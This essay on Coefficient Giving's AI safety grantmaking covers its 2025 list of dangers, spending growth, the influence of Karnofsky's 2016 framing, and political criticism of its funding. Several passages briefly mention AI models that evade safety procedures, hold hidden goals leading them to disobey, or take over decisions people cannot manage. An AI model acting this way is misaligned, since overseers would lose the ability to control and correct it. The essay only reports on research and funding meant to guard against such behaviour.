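Coefficient Giving still spends most of its AI money on preventing the kind of catastrophe Karnofsky wrote about in 2016. But its current list of dangers draws as much on the documents from 2015 and 2017 as on the 2016 ones, and its spending has grown rapidly mostly for recent reasons.

### The dangers it named in 2025

Berger and Oehlsen, the organisation's chief executive and president, explained its approach to AI in the second of three linked essays. The third, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), came out on 2 October 2025, so theirs had appeared by then. They were particularly concerned about three dangers:

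- **Extreme misuse:** someone could use AI to engineer pathogens deadlier and more contagious than natural ones, or an authoritarian government could entrench itself with surveillance and personalised propaganda.
- **Loss of control:** people could hand critical decisions to AI agents faster than they can safely manage.
- **Rapid change:** military and information systems could change too quickly for other countries to react, so that a crisis escalates without anyone intending it.

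Extreme misuse is a more detailed version of Karnofsky's misuse risk. He mentioned terrorists and authoritarians but not what they would build. Loss of control overlaps with his accident risk, but the emphasis has changed. The accidents he described began with a flaw in the system, such as a badly specified goal, whereas loss of control could also happen if people handed over too many decisions to systems that worked well.

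Of the dangers on the 2025 list, rapid change has the least to do with the 2016 post. Karnofsky treated speed as making every other risk worse, and his remaining category was mostly about jobs, which the 2025 list omits. The closest precedent for this danger is automated military strategy, which Amodei warned about in 2015 and Karnofsky left out.

The organisation's shorter statements have changed less. The old web page that sent readers to Karnofsky's post listed misuse, accidents and harmful societal effects. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), which renamed the programme Navigating Transformative AI, lists misuse, accidents, loss of control and drastic societal change. It keeps the original order but adds loss of control and describes the societal danger in stronger terms.

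### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

Berger and Oehlsen sort grants by what society would need in order to cope, rather than by danger. Their headings are visibility, safeguards and capacity.

Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do. Developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities before they build it, so thousands of people might already be using a model when its developer learns that it can help design a pathogen. Coefficient Giving therefore funds tests such as Cybench, which testers use before a model's release to measure how well it can hack. It also funds Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on computing power and AI progress.

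Safeguards can be technical or political. Redwood Research, for example, designs safety procedures meant to work even if a model is trying to get round them. On the political side, Berger and Oehlsen favour "if-then" policies, under which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches some dangerous ability. They also list laws that would require large developers to adopt safety practices, including California's SB 53.

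Capacity means trained people and organisations for them to work in. Some of these investments were small at first. The programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and that by MATS's own count over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

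The division between misuse and accidents is of little use in this scheme. The same evaluators may test whether an AI system could help terrorists make bioweapons (misuse) and whether it has hidden goals that could lead it to disobey (accidents). Graduates of a training programme can likewise go on to work on either problem.

Berger and Oehlsen share some of Karnofsky's caution about regulation. They often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and they are usually sceptical of any rule that would not reduce the worst risks. But Karnofsky thought regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, while Berger and Oehlsen think governments have many tools they "can and should use right now".

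Berger and Oehlsen also think it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of races, because a rival that expects to stay behind has Fearon's motive for preventive war. The two aims are compatible if the leading country uses part of its lead to take precautions. One bill they cite with approval is an attempt to combine the aims. It would impose safety and security practices on large developers, but its title, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, may get more attention from Chinese officials than its safety rules.

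Coefficient Giving has also advertised for a China specialist to support Chinese work on AI safety and cooperation between China and the West. Berger and Oehlsen do not explain how large a lead in AI would be enough, or what a democracy should do with one.

### Where the money goes

The organisation's AI grants have grown about sixfold in two years. Oehlsen gave the yearly totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, about 18 months after taking over the AI work in March 2025. The governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

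| Year | AI total | Technical safety research | Governance and policy | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million | Up to $122 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | Over $140 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $240 million in three grants alone | Expected to grow | Over $150 million by about September |

Oehlsen described the AI totals as covering technical safety, security and field-building, which leaves some doubt about whether they include governance. They probably do, because technical research and governance together came to about $297 million in 2025, and the remaining $54 million is a plausible sum for training and other field-building. Governance would then be about 40% of that year's AI total. If the total excludes governance, the share is about 29%. The table's 2024 ceiling also assumes that the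 total includes governance.

Either way, Open Philanthropy probably spent more on governance in 2025 than in all the years up to 2020 combined. Growth has been uneven because a few large awards dominate some years. In 2021, for example, CSET and GovAI alone received about $49 million.

The largest recent awards are for technical work. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research, nearly three times the grant that launched CSET. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years, a grant recommended by Muehlhauser and one other grantmaker. Think tanks also remain important recipients, and Open Philanthropy has paid RAND and the Center for a New American Security to study how to build controls into AI chips and how to stop thieves copying a model. Open Philanthropy's *University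 of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* lists smaller governance grants, including $1,461,194 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and $828,049 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The governance team opened its first public call for proposals in 2024 and closed it on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* covered six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to evaluate models or secure them against theft
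- government policies, worked out in enough detail for officials to adopt
- policies for AI companies
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis of how AI might develop and cause harm

The second of these is the detailed drafting that Muehlhauser had found missing in 2023. Staff closed the call because they wanted to spend more time looking for gaps and filling them. The main open invitation is now to people willing to start organisations. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and offers to fund founders who will build similar institutions for AI.

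Two other plans would have surprised readers of the 2016 post. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised jobs on a new team in Washington, where each grantmaker would probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, partly to build coalitions across party lines. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* described a job funding polling, media work and advertising campaigns about transformative AI. Karnofsky had worried that people paid to talk about misuse would try to draw as much attention to it as possible.

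### Misuse and concentrated power

Coefficient Giving now has a programme focused on misuse, but it is part of its biosecurity work rather than its AI work. The biosecurity team concentrates on the deliberate misuse of biotechnology, and its budget has grown about fivefold since 2024. When inviting biosecurity proposals in 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons. Much of the team's work, such as better masks and systems for detecting new diseases, would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

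This money does not go back to Karnofsky's post. Open Philanthropy had prioritised hiring a biosecurity specialist over AI before the 2015 investigation was finished, so it would very likely have had a biosecurity programme anyway, though AI has made that work more urgent.

The AI programme addresses misuse mainly through technical work. In 2024 the technical team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of AI agents, some of which help governments and companies measure whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or create a pandemic. Researchers also study how to stop users from extracting dangerous abilities and how to keep criminals from stealing a model. For years no one on staff was clearly responsible for this kind of security, and Berger has admitted that they were probably too slow to hire someone for it.

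Concentration of power gets much less attention. Berger and Oehlsen mention authoritarian control as a worry, but nearly all their examples of useful work concern weapons, cyberattacks or disobedient AI. The governance call had no separate heading for coups or for a company taking too much power, although applicants could have proposed either as strategic analysis. Tom Davidson, the lead author of the report on AI-enabled coups and one of Open Philanthropy's longest-serving AI strategists, left in 2025. Berger was glad that research organisations such as Forethought could now support this sort of thinking. He also wrote that a good theoretical paper is a long way from a funding plan, which may partly explain why the subject has attracted few visible grants.

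### Did the 2016 framing cause the funding?

In 2016, Karnofsky argued that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and cause a catastrophe, and he divided the possible catastrophes into misuse and accidents. Both ideas could have shaped later grants, but the evidence of a lasting effect is much better for the first.

Staff have often cited the 2016 framing. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its governance grants, Muehlhauser referred readers to the 2016 posts for the meaning of transformative AI and the reasons for focusing on it. The governance call used the same threshold and excluded work that had no major bearing on global catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) quoted Karnofsky's forecast and his warning about misuse and major accidents, and called this early view very prescient. The governance call's rule is stronger evidence than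 Berger's quotation, because the rule decided which applications to reject, while a chief executive looking back over nine years has an obvious reason to pick out a document that has aged well.

Staff continuity partly supports the same conclusion. Muehlhauser was at the organisation in 2016 and still leads its governance team. But Karnofsky has left, as have Davidson and two other long-serving strategists, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Oehlsen and Berger, who were in charge during the fastest growth, both came to AI from other areas. Oehlsen joined in 2021 and previously ran the work on global health and wellbeing. Berger also spent most of his career there on global health and related causes, and wrote in his 2026 letter that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind as AI, which he had half expected to slow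 down, kept improving.

Repeat grants are harder to interpret, because a funder may renew a grant out of attachment to an idea or because the grantee did well, and the list of awards doesn't show which. Epoch AI's latest award is more than double the total it received in the previous four years, and CSET, GovAI and MATS have all had renewals.

One of several rival explanations for the funding is that Karnofsky's advisers held these views before he published anything. Amodei and Steinhardt had helped with the 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy had already given money to the Future of Life Institute, and Dewey was already working on the cause. Had Karnofsky never written his post, the grants of 2016 and 2017 would probably have been much the same. His own views were also changing, and the post records one stage in that change. 80,000 Hours introduced him in an interview as having gone from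 scepticism to full-time work on AI risk over around 14 years. The advisers' influence explains where the ideas came from, but not why spending multiplied a decade later.

The supply of good grantees explains more about the amounts. Berger wrote that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back the early work, and the size of the CSET grant depended on Matheny being available to run the center. Good grantees are still in short supply. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff wrote that many useful activities had no significant project working on them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. But Open Philanthropy helped create the supply of grantees by funding MATS, GovAI and scholarships, and it did so because of beliefs it held in 2016. The supply also does not explain the choice of subject, since plenty of able people were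 already working on algorithmic bias.

The timing of the expansion in policy work fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when politicians suddenly wanted advice. Technical research fits less well, because spending on it was still only $46 million in 2024 and then more than tripled. Berger blamed the delay on trouble hiring senior people, disappointment with earlier technical grants, and his staff's slowness to notice that better models had made safety experiments more useful.

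This delay is also evidence against the idea that the 2016 framing influenced how much was spent. Karnofsky had been keenest on technical research into accidents, but funding for technical work grew quickly only once the organisation had a new team leader, a detailed call for proposals and more capable models to study. If his priorities alone had determined spending, that funding should have grown early and steadily.

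Governments' own interest can explain some of the policy grants, because officials need advice only if they plan to act. But Berger noted that there was less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and the governance team still moved over $140 million in 2025. Political opposition may even have encouraged the spending by persuading staff that their side needed more help.

Money and expectations probably explain most of the increase in 2026. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by about September it was on course to roughly triple. Oehlsen attributed the urgency to signs that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. She also wanted grantees to be ready for a possible wave of new donations, and Good Ventures was eager to give faster.

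The 2016 framing is most useful for explaining what Open Philanthropy will not fund. ChatGPT led many people to spend money on AI's effects on schools, artists or the news. Open Philanthropy instead gave more to work on catastrophes, because it had decided years earlier that these were what mattered. The distinction between misuse and accidents had no comparable effect. It still appears in the lists of dangers, but the organisation has never used it to divide its budget.

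### The argument over influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, ran the fellowship. Its leader, Remco Zwetsloot, had written about structural risk with Dafoe. Some fellows worked for politicians who were shaping AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. Some also suspected that licensing rules would protect leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had close ties to Open Philanthropy.

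Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda. The arrangement was not new, as scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress for decades. But the denials only partly answer the criticism. A funder can influence policy without giving anyone instructions if it can decide which kinds of experts are plentiful in Washington. Congress has few technical staff, so even a small number of fellows can have considerable influence.

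In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of the money for AI safety and that other donors could correct its blind spots. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of all the money the guide counts. The guide's estimates imply that this share will fall to a little over half in 2026, as Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and others give more.

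Policy groups have a particular reason to want several donors, because politicians judge them partly by who funds them. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative funders, and many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving now advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety, so the money comes from more sources, but the same people still give the advice. Open Philanthropy's job advertisement *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* described a governance team of nine people who hoped to distribute over $150 million a year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

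Berger and Oehlsen's best defence is that they fund people who disagree with them and with one another. They had supported researchers who found that AI models could help people with little laboratory training to develop pathogens, and a RAND study that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. They gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their own views on AI risk. These examples show real openness, but the disagreements are about how large a catastrophic risk is. Someone who thinks the whole subject is a distraction would have had difficulty getting a grant from the governance team.

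Opposition grew more organised in 2024 and 2025. Berger had not expected so strong a reaction, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it, for instance with the first version of a California bill that the governor later vetoed. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said it had renamed its AI programme partly because some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI or technological progress in general.

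By 2026, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) described in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Critics replied that the attacks distracted from the public's own growing concern about AI. The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argued that organisations that warn about AI's harms have backing from people close to Anthropic.

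Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, and Muehlhauser has sat on its board. These connections are a good reason to check the groups' arguments carefully and to discount any recommendation that would favour Anthropic. They do not show that the warnings are false, and Open Philanthropy was giving similar warnings for years before Anthropic existed.

Progressives have a different complaint. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argued that if AI safety advocates truly believed in the catastrophes they describe, they would sacrifice some of their other preferences to prevent them. Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to remain a bipartisan cause, and they dislike many rules aimed at smaller harms. Both positions make it harder to ally with people whose main quarrel is with the technology industry.

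AI companies, executives and investors also gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than the governance team granted in all of 2025, and its grants also had to cover research and training around the world. This weakens the claim that one philanthropist's money dominates AI policy, but the two sums do not represent opposing camps, because Anthropic is among the companies that gave.

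Funding sources may soon be even harder to separate. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase in safety funding depends on two stock-market listings. Groups that call for limits on AI companies would then rely on donors whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices.
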